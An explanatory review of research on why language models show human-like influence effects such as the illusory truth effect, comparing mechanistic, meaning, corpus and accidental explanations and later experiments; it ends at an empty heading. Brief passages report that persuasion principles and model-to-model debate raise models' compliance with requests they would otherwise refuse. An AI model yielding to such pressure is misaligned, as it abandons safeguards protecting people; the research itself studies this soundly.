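# Why language models show human-like persuasion and belief effects: the competing explanations and how to test them

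## The effects to be explained and the four kinds of explanation

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often change their answers under the same influences that change people's minds. Repetition is the simplest case. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, even when nobody has given them any evidence for it. Psychologists have known of this since 1977 and call it the illusory truth effect. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, looked for it in GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI. They had the model rate statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" for interest or some other quality, then reminded it of those ratings and asked how true a new list of statements was. Statements that the model had already met got higher truth ratings than fresh ones,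 and a thousand human volunteers showed the same pattern. The model had learned nothing about aqueducts in between. (A workshop published the paper that July as *Large Language Models respond to Influence like Humans*.)

An influence effect is a change in a stated belief, rating or answer caused by earlier input, such as a repeated sentence, a slanted news story, an argument or somebody's opinion. Nobody designed GPT-3 to model human psychology, so its resemblance to people needs explaining, and several distinct explanations are possible.

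### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token comes next. After "John took his hat and", GPT-3 gave "left" a probability of 31%, "went" 19% and "coat" 13%. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model produces a truth rating in the same way. Its input is a page of instructions and statements, and the rating is the number it writes next.

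The prompt is the text that a user or experimenter supplies. The context is everything the model has as input at a given moment, including earlier turns of a conversation and its own replies. GPT-3 has no memory of earlier prompts. For the repetition experiment, Griffin and colleagues considered using separate prompts for the first ratings and the truth ratings, but nothing would have connected them, so they copied the earlier ratings into the second prompt. The human volunteers had to remember the statements, while the model had them in its input, a few hundred words back, so the two situations were less alike than one might assume from the matching results.

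Earlier text can also leave a trace in the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which GPT-3 has about 200 billion. Training changes the weights but a prompt does not, a distinction also made in *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, about 500 billion words for GPT-3. The result is a base model, which is not yet a chatbot. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it.

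Those later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of its own answers in which people have marked the one they like better. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums or pieces of code. An influence effect could arise in pretraining or in any of these later stages. Pretraining text may describe many people who come to accept what they keep hearing, and raters who like agreeable answers may teach a model to agree.

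### What "belief" means when said of a model

In this literature, a model's belief usually means the answer or rating it gives to a question about what is true. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a stated belief as a response $y$ to a question $x$, drawn from the model's distribution $p(y \mid x)$, which doesn't require conscious conviction. A belief shift is the change from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, with no prior context, to $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $c$ is the accumulated text. The paper defines shifts in behaviour the same way, with an action in place of the response.

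A single answer may not measure anything stable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking each model sixteen different questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers checked whether one hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict held-back responses. For the most capable models, this number ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The probability such a model gave when asked directly had over 90% of that predictive power. In weaker models, the hidden number predicted responses less well, and answers also changed when equivalent problems were worded differently. Much research on influence uses small or old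 models, whose single ratings are the least reliable.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability after each round. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A belief in this sense depends partly on the weights and partly on the context, so "what GPT-3 believes" is shorthand for what it answers in a certain setting.

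*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When a rating changes after new input, the rating alone therefore does not show whether the model revised an estimate or started to write as a different sort of character.

### Two directions of influence

Models also change people's minds. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) distinguishes between models as persuaders, as targets of persuasion and as judges of it. Most of the effects described so far concern models being influenced. Research on models as persuaders measures changes in people, and it has found large ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models shifted attitudes more than elite debaters did.

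Explaining the illusory truth effect in GPT-3 is a different task from explaining why a voter changed their mind after talking to a chatbot, though both involve language models and persuasion. The first explanation has to account for a network's output, and the second for a person's response to such output. Something can persuade people without being open to persuasion itself, as a pamphlet does. The two effects may have a common source, because the training text contains both skilled arguments and people giving way to them, but researchers would need to show this separately for each effect.

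### The classification of Griffin and colleagues

Griffin and colleagues proposed four types of explanation for influence effects in models, and a method for investigating each. Besides the effect of repetition, they wanted to explain a result from their own experiment with GPT-3. They had the model pose as survey respondents from fifteen countries and gave it a mock news article that warned of falling purchasing power. The simulated readers found the article more persuasive when it blamed politicians and less persuasive when it blamed immigrants. Human readers had reacted the same way in an earlier study, which surprised the researchers who ran it.

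A *mechanistic* explanation describes the computation the network performs on a particular input. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to find one. The standard account of the illusory truth effect in people is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Something similar could happen in a network. Its internal activity presumably differs when a statement has already appeared in the prompt, and this difference might push the output towards "true". The earlier appearance might also raise the rating by a route unrelated to ease. For the news article, Griffin and colleagues thought that a map of the parts of the network involved "would probably leave one none the wiser".

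A *meaning* explanation attributes the effect to what the words mean to the model, and researchers can investigate it by talking to the model. If part of the meaning of "politician" is someone whose actions often turn out badly, then a predicted slump becomes more believable when the article says that politicians are causing it. Researchers could check this by surveying the model's opinions of politicians, much as political scientists survey voters. Explaining the effect of repetition this way would make it part of the meaning of "true" that the word suits statements one has heard before, which Griffin and colleagues admit may seem odd.

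How odd it seems depends on one's theory of meaning, and theirs comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he proposed that for a large class of cases, though not for all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". The linguist Zellig Harris made a related idea measurable. Harris (1954) observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some contexts, and concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". He held that the structure of language and the structure of meaning are similar in some respects but not identical. For Wittgenstein, use is something people do with words in their lives, whereas Harris's distributions are patterns among words, which are all that a model trained only on text has. If "true" occurs near repeated claims often enough,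 a meaning explanation can count that as part of the word's use, but only in Harris's narrower sense.

Griffin and colleagues call the third type *parrot*. On this account, the training text contains traces of people being influenced, and the model reproduces them when it predicts text. To explain the repetition effect, the text would have to contain, roughly, many cases of people believing often-repeated statements. Researchers can investigate this by studying the training text. They can also alter the text and see whether the effect changes.

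The name comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that language pairs form with meaning, and that training text supplies only the form. Anyone who follows Harris will disagree, since he held that the arrangement of forms already contains a good deal about meaning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same dispute by looking inside the network, and weighs the view that models rely on superficial statistics against signs that they build more substantial internal structures.

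The explanation does not depend on how that argument is resolved. It concerns where a dependency came from, and a model could pick up a habit from its training text whether or not it understands anything. "Corpus explanation" (a corpus is a body of text) is a better name because it avoids the insult.

In an *accidental* explanation, the effect also comes from training, but the model has learned a dependency that the training text does not contain. The network generalised wrongly, perhaps because its design favours certain patterns. Such an error would produce a repetition effect in the model even if the text contained no trace of one, and the resemblance to humans would be a coincidence. This explanation is the hardest of the four to establish, because researchers have to find the dependency inside the model and also show that it is missing from the training text.

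Griffin and colleagues call the four types of explanation "not mutually exclusive", and they combine them when discussing repetition. A mechanism inside the network might implement a meaning, and that mechanism might exist because of a regularity in the training text. Showing that one explanation holds therefore does not by itself rule out another.

The scheme's corpus explanation covers traces of influence in natural language, but not habits a model learned in post-training because human raters rewarded them. This omission matters more now than in early 2023. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, found that classic principles of persuasion also raise models' compliance with requests they should refuse, and they tentatively attribute this to a combination of the training text and human feedback. It seems best to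 treat the preference data as one more thing the model has "read" and to examine it separately from the pretraining text.

### What depends on the choice

How to remove an effect depends on which explanation is right. If a model learned its response to repetition from the training text, then filtering or rewriting that text should weaken the response. If raters rewarded the response, changing the text would do little, and the developer would have to change the rewards. If an identifiable part of the network produces it, an engineer might be able to suppress that part without retraining the model. An effect that is part of a word's meaning is harder to remove, because any change to how the model uses "true" or "politician" will also affect other answers.

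Knowing which explanation is correct also helps predict whether an effect will appear in the next model. There is some reason to expect an effect to persist if it comes from the training corpus, since developers use broadly similar collections of human writing, and much less if it comes from an accident of one network's design. The evidence so far is mixed. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, ran a repetition test on four newer models and found four different patterns, including one model whose truth ratings did not change. They suggest that training decisions shape the response more than a model's size or family alone. This counts against any explanation based only on what all large collections of text have in common.

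The choice of explanation also matters when researchers use models in place of people. Griffin and colleagues compare GPT-3 to a laboratory mouse, an imperfect substitute that is still good enough to learn from. It is also cheaper, since their thousand simulated participants in the repetition study cost about $200 and the human ones cost a few thousand dollars. But mice share an evolutionary history with humans, which gives researchers a reason to expect a drug to act similarly in both, while models share only our writing. If a corpus explanation is right, a model can stand in for people where writing preserves the relevant pattern and may fail without warning elsewhere. The news study contains a possible example of such a failure. Articles blaming politicians or immigrants more easily mobilised human readers who felt that society had treated them unfairly. The simulated readers showed no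 such interaction, even though their answers did respond to the level of grievance in the prompt. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain no trace of the interaction, though they also mention flaws in their simulation and limits of the network. If the match between model and human is instead an accident, there is no reason to expect it to survive a change in the experiment, and a researcher who tried out a new condition on the model would learn only about the model.

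## Checking that the effect exists and resembles the human one

Psychologists have studied the illusory truth effect for almost fifty years, so there are many human results to compare with a model's. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had college students judge whether 60 statements were true and say how sure they felt. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other fields, and were plausible but obscure enough that few students would know the answer. The students gave ratings three times, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, and ratings of the others did not change.

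Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. The effect was similar for true and false statements, and paraphrases worked about as well as exact repetition. It was weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for plain statements (0.41), and nearly vanished (0.10) when people had judged the statements' truth at first exposure. When a statement was marked as false at first exposure, repetition on average lowered its later truth rating. A model that behaves like people should match at least some of these details as well as the direction of the effect.

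The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement. According to Hassan and Barber's *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), fluency and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat one as a sign of the other. Some of the evidence doesn't involve repetition. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz found that people judged statements in an easily readable font truer than statements in a font that was hard to read. More repetition should also increase fluency, and therefore how true a statement seems. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings kept rising.

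*The Trajectory of Truth* predicts that the effect should shrink as the delay grows, because fluency should fade with time. The pooled studies support this only weakly. The average effect was 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week, but Ye and colleagues found no reliable decline once they controlled for other differences between studies. They also discuss the referential theory, a newer account that is compatible with the fluency account. It holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent.

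### An exposure phase and a test phase for GPT-3

Most experiments now have two phases. In the exposure phase, people attend to some statements, for instance by rating how interesting they are. In the test phase, they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Griffin and colleagues considered four ways to adapt this design to a model that keeps nothing from one prompt to the next.

The simplest design, a separate prompt for each phase, would not work because the model has no memory between prompts. Another option was to fine-tune GPT-3 on the statements, which would have left a trace in the weights. The researchers thought this was more like learning facts at school than like the standard experiment.

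They could also have left the first prompt and its ratings in place and added the test task underneath. They decided against this for practical reasons. GPT-3 rated long lists reliably only if it repeated each statement beside its rating, so every statement would have appeared twice during exposure, and the prompt would have used up much of the 4,000 tokens that the model could process. Instead, they wrote a new prompt for the test phase. It began with a summary of the earlier ratings (for example, that the model had given "Most frogs are green" a 2 for interest), followed by a request for the new ratings.

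The researchers wrote about 200 statements and kept 100. Participants rated statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment on scales from 1 to 6, with sentiment ranging from "very sad" to "very cheerful". Each simulated participant rated 32 statements in the exposure phase and 32 in the test phase. Sixteen statements appeared in both phases, covering every pairing of an exposure scale with a test scale. The thousand human volunteers, all UK residents, rated the same sequences of statements on the same scales as the thousand simulated participants, which makes the comparison unusually close.

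The three extra scales check for the mere exposure effect, in which repetition can raise many kinds of ratings, including how much people like something or how important they think it is. If a repeated statement also seems more interesting, more important and more cheerful, its higher truth rating may have nothing to do with truth. Few studies of people have checked this, and Griffin and colleagues knew of no earlier one that had used all four scales in every combination.

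The other control is to include new statements in the test phase. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule for all tests of bias in models, which must present each item with and without the suspected trigger and count only the difference. The rule matters because GPT-3 and people can disagree about a statement before any repetition. In the GPT-3 study, GPT-3 gave the new statement "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the top of the scale, whereas people gave it 2.0. For "The Ohio Penguins are a baseball team", people were undecided, with an average of 3.7, and GPT-3 gave it 1.6. Ratings taken only after repetition would mostly have reflected disagreements like these.

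### How far the ratings moved

Let $r$ be a statement's average rating when it is new and $r'$ its average after exposure. Researchers usually assume that repetition adds a constant amount. Griffin and colleagues saw in their data that statements which already seemed true gained less, so they fitted a line with two parameters:

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

The offset is the rise for a statement that starts at 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The tilt is how much that rise changes for each additional point in the starting rating. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in GPT-3, and the tilt was −0.15 in people and −0.18 in GPT-3.

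A statement rated 2.5 when new, one point below the midpoint, rises when repeated to 2.5 + 0.26 + 0.15 = 2.91 in people and 2.5 + 0.54 + 0.18 = 3.22 in GPT-3. A statement that starts at 5 rises to only about 5.04 in people and to 5.27 in GPT-3. These figures are for statements that participants had first rated on one of the other three scales.

The offsets make GPT-3 look twice as susceptible as people, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.22 to 0.95 for GPT-3 and from 0.12 to 0.39 for people. GPT-3's response also varied much more from statement to statement than people's did. Griffin and colleagues were not fully confident that the result would hold for a list of statements written by someone else. They had tried drawing sentences at random from Wikipedia, but found them too similar to one another.

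On the other three scales, no offset differed reliably from zero in either people or GPT-3. This is the best evidence that the effect in GPT-3 was specific to truth. However, exposure pulled GPT-3's sentiment and importance ratings towards the middle of the scale (a tilt of −0.19 for each, with intervals that exclude zero), and people showed no clear sign of this.

The effect also disappeared when the participants had already rated the statement for truth in the exposure phase. The offset was then −0.07 in people and 0.00 in GPT-3. This agrees with the human literature, but it is weaker evidence of a likeness than it seems, because GPT-3's prompt contained its earlier truth rating of the same statement, and a model that copied that rating would show no change. People may have remembered some of their earlier ratings, but they could not see them.

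### The same statements in a news feed

The GPT-3 result came from a single model, which OpenAI has since retired. Bouleimen and colleagues used the same 100 statements to test four newer models in a simulation of social media. They told each model to behave like a Twitter user and showed it five news feeds in turn, each with four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other fifteen posts appeared once each. The model could reshare a post, comment on it or ignore it. Then, in the same conversation, it used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the repeated statement and three it had not seen before.

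The researchers ran this for every statement on each of the four scales, with ten different sets of surrounding posts, and ran each combination three times. They tested three of the models at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). This produced 336,000 ratings in total. The table gives the average difference in ratings between repeated and new statements.

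| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma, a model from Google, shows an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its ratings on the other three scales. In Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, importance ratings rose even more than truth ratings, which looks like mere exposure. Repetition did not change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and slightly lowered its interest ratings. Llama, from Meta, gave slightly higher truth ratings but lower ratings on the other three scales. Testing only one of these models would have given a clear answer,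 but that answer would have depended on which model was tested.

The verdict on Gemma is somewhat doubtful. All four of its ratings rose, whereas only truth ratings rose in GPT-3 and in people. When Bouleimen and colleagues fitted the line with offset and tilt, now centred on 4, Gemma's truth and importance ratings rose by nearly the same amount for a statement that starts at 4 (0.87 and 0.88 at the higher temperature). The averages in the table differ largely because the statements had different starting ratings. Gemma's boosts shrink as the starting rating rises, and the figures imply that new statements were rated higher for importance than for truth. About two thirds of the statements are false, which would help keep the truth ratings low. With more believable statements, Gemma might have looked more like Qwen. Control scales are therefore most informative when statements start at similar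 levels on all of them.

Besides repeating posts, the news feed also kept the model's own reactions in the conversation. In a published sample run, the model ignores a post about women with unusually good colour vision three times, reshares it twice and then rates it 5, "possibly true". Having just reshared the claim may have influenced the rating. GPT-3's prompt had a similar complication, since each repeated statement came with an earlier rating on some scale. Repeating the statement without any reaction from the model would isolate the effect of repetition better.

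Differences between sets of surrounding posts accounted for 25.3% of the variance in the ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves (24.3%). Repetition, scale and model together explained only 6.4%. The effect of repetition can still be real, and averaging over many contexts cancels much of the variation, but researchers who use one fixed context could easily mistake the influence of its filler posts for that of repetition. Running the same prompt more times would not help, because the three identical runs gave practically identical ratings even at the high temperature. Ratings from new contexts and new statements would be more useful.

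The difference between GPT-3 and GPT-5-nano is hard to explain because Bouleimen and colleagues changed the number of repetitions, the rating scale and the model's role as well as the model itself. They also had no human participants in the news feed to compare with. All four of their models are small because simulating many users requires fast models. Running both designs on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

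### Larger shifts after debate and reading

Repetition is a weak form of influence, and a long discussion can change models' answers far more. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, two models either debated a question from opposite sides or spent ten rounds with one trying to persuade the other. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after debates and 72.7% after the other model tried to persuade it by supplying information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% and 27.2%, respectively.

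Other models in the study only read. The researchers gave them up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and thinkers, and asked them 51 survey questions on matters such as gun control before and after the reading. xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models did their own research on the web instead, the shifts were mostly smaller, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers. The researchers noticed that the research software tended to collect short excerpts and summaries, so the models saw much less of the original text.

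These percentages are not directly comparable to the repetition effect. A repeated sentence contains no new evidence, so any rise in its truth rating is unjustified. A debate contains arguments, so some of the changes may have been reasonable. Half of the debate questions were also user requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. A shift on those questions is a change in what the model is willing to do, not in its view of what is true or right. GPT-5's large shifts in debates are therefore consistent with the lack of a repetition effect in its smaller relative, GPT-5-nano.

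To test whether the arguments in the texts caused the shifts, the researchers removed the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question and repeated the experiment on two models. The shifts did not consistently shrink. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. This suggests that the general tone or viewpoint of a long text can change a model's answers even when little of the text is about the topic. But the method for choosing sentences measures similarity of wording and subject, so it may miss a passage that is relevant to gun control but doesn't resemble a question about it. The study also had no condition in which the models read a long, politically neutral text. That condition would serve as a control, like the fresh statements in the repetition experiments, by showing how many answers change after a model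 reads 80,000 words without a political slant.

A model's stated beliefs may also differ from its actions. The researchers gave models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choice in 40.0% of cases and its stated beliefs in 24.9%, while GPT-5's choices changed less than its stated beliefs. In longer conversations, stated beliefs changed mostly early on, while choices kept changing for longer. An experiment that records only ratings could miss part of an effect or overstate its practical importance.

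### When the training text describes the experiment

Human volunteers have rarely read the research on the experiment they are in, but a language model's training text probably includes papers and textbooks that describe the illusory truth effect and its usual result. If the model produces the expected result because the prompt resembles those descriptions, the experiment measures the model's knowledge of psychology rather than the effect itself.

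Models have such knowledge. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions and scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a given score. This does not show that they use this knowledge in an ordinary experiment. Testing whether they do requires varying how recognisable the experiment is.

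*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gave models text versions of human experiments, the best known of which is Solomon Asch's on conformity. In Asch's experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches another after several actors have all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of participants' answers go along with the group. In Bose's version, scripted companions replaced the actors. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the material was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, which for Asch's experiment meant strings of symbols instead of lines.

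gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials with the textbook lines and 39.2% with the invented symbols. It often stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case. But when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as a warm person who values harmony, the larger one conformed in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines and 3.8% with the symbols. This difference is roughly what one would expect if the model were recalling a famous study. Bose also warns that naming the experiment may work as an instruction, because telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment comes close to telling it to conform. No one has yet run the obvious check, which is to give the experiment a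 wrong name.

Bose did not test the illusory truth effect. Neither of the two repetition experiments named the effect in its prompts, which on this evidence avoids one large problem. A model might still recognise the set-up without being told. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of rules for simulations with many models, recommends that researchers check whether a model can infer what a study is about. For the repetition effect, researchers could easily do this by showing the model the full prompt in a separate run and asking what the experimenter expects to find. The control scales offer only limited protection against such recognition, because a model acting out the textbook result would also raise its truth ratings and leave its other ratings unchanged.

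The test statements can also end up in a model's training data. Griffin and colleagues wrote new statements, and Bouleimen and colleagues chose their list partly because it was not available online, apart from the examples in the 2023 paper. They then printed nearly all of it in their appendix, sorted into true and false. The training data of a model trained on text from after September 2026 may therefore include the list and its answers, so the next experiment needs new statements. Bouleimen and colleagues acknowledge that even unpublished statements can overlap in content with the training text, and they suggest using synthetic statements that could not plausibly appear there. The debate study partly did this by having models write new moral questions from 39 principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*.

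Invented material also has a drawback, as another of Bose's experiments shows. It tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The number had no effect when gpt-oss-120B was asked about real quantities, where it gave the answer it had learned, but it more or less repeated the number when asked about invented commodities. This may not be a bias at all, since the number was the only information it had. Repeated statements about invented places or products could have the same problem, because a model with no other information might reasonably give some weight to a claim that keeps appearing. People show the repetition effect even for statements they have the knowledge to judge. A fair comparison would therefore use several sets of new statements, ranging from facts the model has learned well to claims it could not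 have learned, and would check whether the effect changes across that range as it does in people.

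## Working out what each explanation predicts

Griffin and colleagues suggested several explanations for why repetition might raise GPT-3's truth ratings, but tested none of them, and most fit the published ratings equally well. To choose between them, a researcher needs results that one explanation predicts and another rules out. It is best to write these predictions down before the experiment, because a flexible explanation can be made to fit almost any result afterwards.

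### Five accounts of the repetition effect

The fluency account comes from psychology, so applying it to a language model requires a counterpart to ease of processing. Predictability is the obvious candidate, because a statement's tokens are usually much more predictable when the statement has already appeared in the prompt. If this pushes the model's rating towards "true", then anything else that makes a statement more predictable should also raise its rating, as an easily readable font raised people's ratings.

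The earlier appearance could also affect the rating without involving ease. In GPT-3's prompt, each repeated statement had its earlier rating beside it. Attention heads, the network components that copy information from some tokens to others, could have carried forward that rating, or just the fact that the statement had appeared. Griffin and colleagues also mention exposure during training, which would act through the weights. Huang and colleagues liken the illusory truth effect to models' high confidence in false claims that occurred often in their training data. But repetition across a training corpus may work quite differently from repetition within one prompt, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

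The other three accounts are the meaning, corpus and accidental explanations. For each of the five accounts, the table gives one result that would support it and one that would count against it.

| Account | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An internal fluency signal pushes ratings towards "true" | Statements that become more predictable without repetition, for instance after text on the same subject, also gain in truth rating | Ratings rise just as much for repeated statements whose predictability hardly changed |
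| A mechanism without fluency | Blocking the link between a statement and its earlier copy removes the effect, while the statement stays as predictable as before | The effect disappears whenever the gain in predictability does, even with that link intact |
| "True" partly means "often said" | The model also favours widely repeated claims when it uses "true" in prompts that repeat nothing | The effect is equally large for a question that avoids the word, such as how many arches a surveyor would count |
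| The training text links repetition with truth | A model trained without the passages that contain this link shows a weaker effect | Removing those passages changes nothing |
| The model learned the link by mistake | The effect appears in a model whose training text demonstrably lacks the link | The effect grows and shrinks with the strength of the link in the text |

The control scales from the repetition experiments do little to separate these accounts. A rise in truth ratings alone, as in GPT-3, is compatible with all five. A rise on every scale, as in Qwen, suggests a general signal of familiarity and makes the meaning account less plausible, because that account concerns only one word. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, which is hard to explain by a signal that makes familiar statements look better in every respect. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that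 no single mechanism explains the behaviour of their four models. If so, researchers may have to fill in the table separately for each model.

### How the accounts combine

A mechanism explains how a network turns a repeated statement into a higher rating, but not why training produced such a network. The corpus and accidental explanations address the second question. Finding the attention heads responsible for the effect would therefore not be evidence against a corpus explanation, nor would finding thousands of passages about people who believe rumours be evidence against fluency.

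The corpus and accidental explanations exclude each other only if they concern the same dependency, which the training text either contains or doesn't. Suppose the text contains many stories in which people come to believe repeated rumours about their neighbours, but nothing similar about aqueducts. A model that rates repeated statements about aqueducts as truer has learned a real link and extended it to cases the text doesn't support. Similarly, if the link is weak in the text but strong in the model, the corpus explains part of the effect and an error explains the rest. So before looking for the effect in a corpus, a researcher should specify the kind of statement and how large a rise in truth ratings the text has to account for.

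Fluency and other mechanisms are competing explanations, but they could operate in the same network and each contribute part of the rise. An experiment that removes one of them may therefore only shrink the effect.

### Does a meaning explanation add anything?

A critic could object that the meaning explanation is empty. If meaning is the pattern of a word's use, then the claim that "true" partly means "often said" might only describe how the training text uses the word, which is the corpus explanation. Or it might only describe the network's tendency to give high truth ratings after repetition, which is the effect to be explained. Griffin and colleagues nearly concede this when they suggest that mechanisms could be the "implementation details" of a meaning.

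The objection works if the repetition effect is the only evidence for a meaning explanation, but it fails if the explanation also predicts other behavior. A model for which "true" partly means "often said" should also tend to link truth to how often something is said when it defines the word, or when it judges whether "everyone says so" is a good reason to believe something. A mechanism that only detects an earlier copy of a statement predicts nothing about these cases. Two networks could also share a meaning but compute it differently, in which case only the meaning explanation would carry over from one to the other.

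The meaning and corpus explanations also predict different results. A novel can describe a village that comes to believe a rumour without the narrator ever calling the rumour true. A model could learn from such text to write gullible villagers without learning that "true" applies to whatever villagers repeat. The repetition effect should then be larger when the prompt casts the model as an ordinary person than when it asks for an encyclopedia entry. If the link between repetition and truth is part of what "true" means, the role should matter less.

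All this depends on evidence from outside the repetition experiment. Griffin and colleagues propose nothing for "true" comparable to their survey of opinions about politicians, so the meaning account of repetition is so far only a possibility.

### Reasonable updating

The classification has no place for the possibility that the model is right to raise its rating. People may write down true statements more often than false ones, in which case seeing a statement is some evidence for it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

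$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{seen})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{seen})} = L \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}, \qquad L = \frac{P(\text{seen}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{seen}\mid\text{false})}$$

If $L$ is 1.5, a statement with a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.6, while one that starts at 0.9 rises only to about 0.93. This fits the finding that repetition had less effect on statements that already seemed true, both in people and in GPT-3. But adding a fixed amount to the network's internal score for "true" could produce exactly the same curve, so the curve's shape can't show whether the model is weighing evidence.

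A better test varies how the statement got into the prompt, because $L$ depends on that. Someone who assembles a list of true and false statements for rating gives no evidence for a statement by including it. The new statements were also in GPT-3's prompt, but once instead of twice. $L$ should therefore have been close to 1, and the rise in GPT-3's truth ratings is hard to justify as updating. By contrast, five independent witnesses would be good evidence, much better than one witness who repeats the claim five times. A model that updates reasonably should respond to that difference, while a pure fluency signal should not.

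### Rewards and the training history of text-davinci-003

Griffin and colleagues had a reason to leave rewards from post-training out of their classification, since they described text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 they used, as trained "without additional training using human feedback". OpenAI's own documentation contradicts this. Its index of models, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), lists text-davinci-003 as a product of reinforcement learning with reward models trained on human comparisons. Scale, the company that supplied the human feedback, gives the same account in Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

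OpenAI described this form of preference training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

Mistakes about training history were common at the time. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an error its author had made for months, which was to attribute odd behaviour in the previous version, text-davinci-002, to reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had actually trained that version by supervised fine-tuning, on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. Griffin and colleagues made the opposite mistake by overlooking a training stage that their model had gone through.

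The correction doesn't change Griffin and colleagues' measurements, but it allows more explanations for them. Raters may have preferred answers that fitted the material in the prompt, and a model trained on their preferences might treat statements that appear there as more credible. The results can't rule this out. Feedback may have mattered even though it was a small part of training. According to The Decoder, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thought that text-davinci-003 "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model. Feedback had therefore changed how the model answered more than what it could do, so it could have changed the model's truth ratings too.

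Searching the original GPT-3's training text would not fully test the corpus explanation for text-davinci-003, which also learned from other data. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-003 descends from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built on code-davinci-002, a model trained on natural language and billions of lines of source code. Comparing these three models would have been a good way to test the reward explanation, which predicts that the repetition effect should be weak or absent in code-davinci-002 and strongest in text-davinci-003. An effect of equal size in all three would count against that explanation.

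### Imitation or convergence

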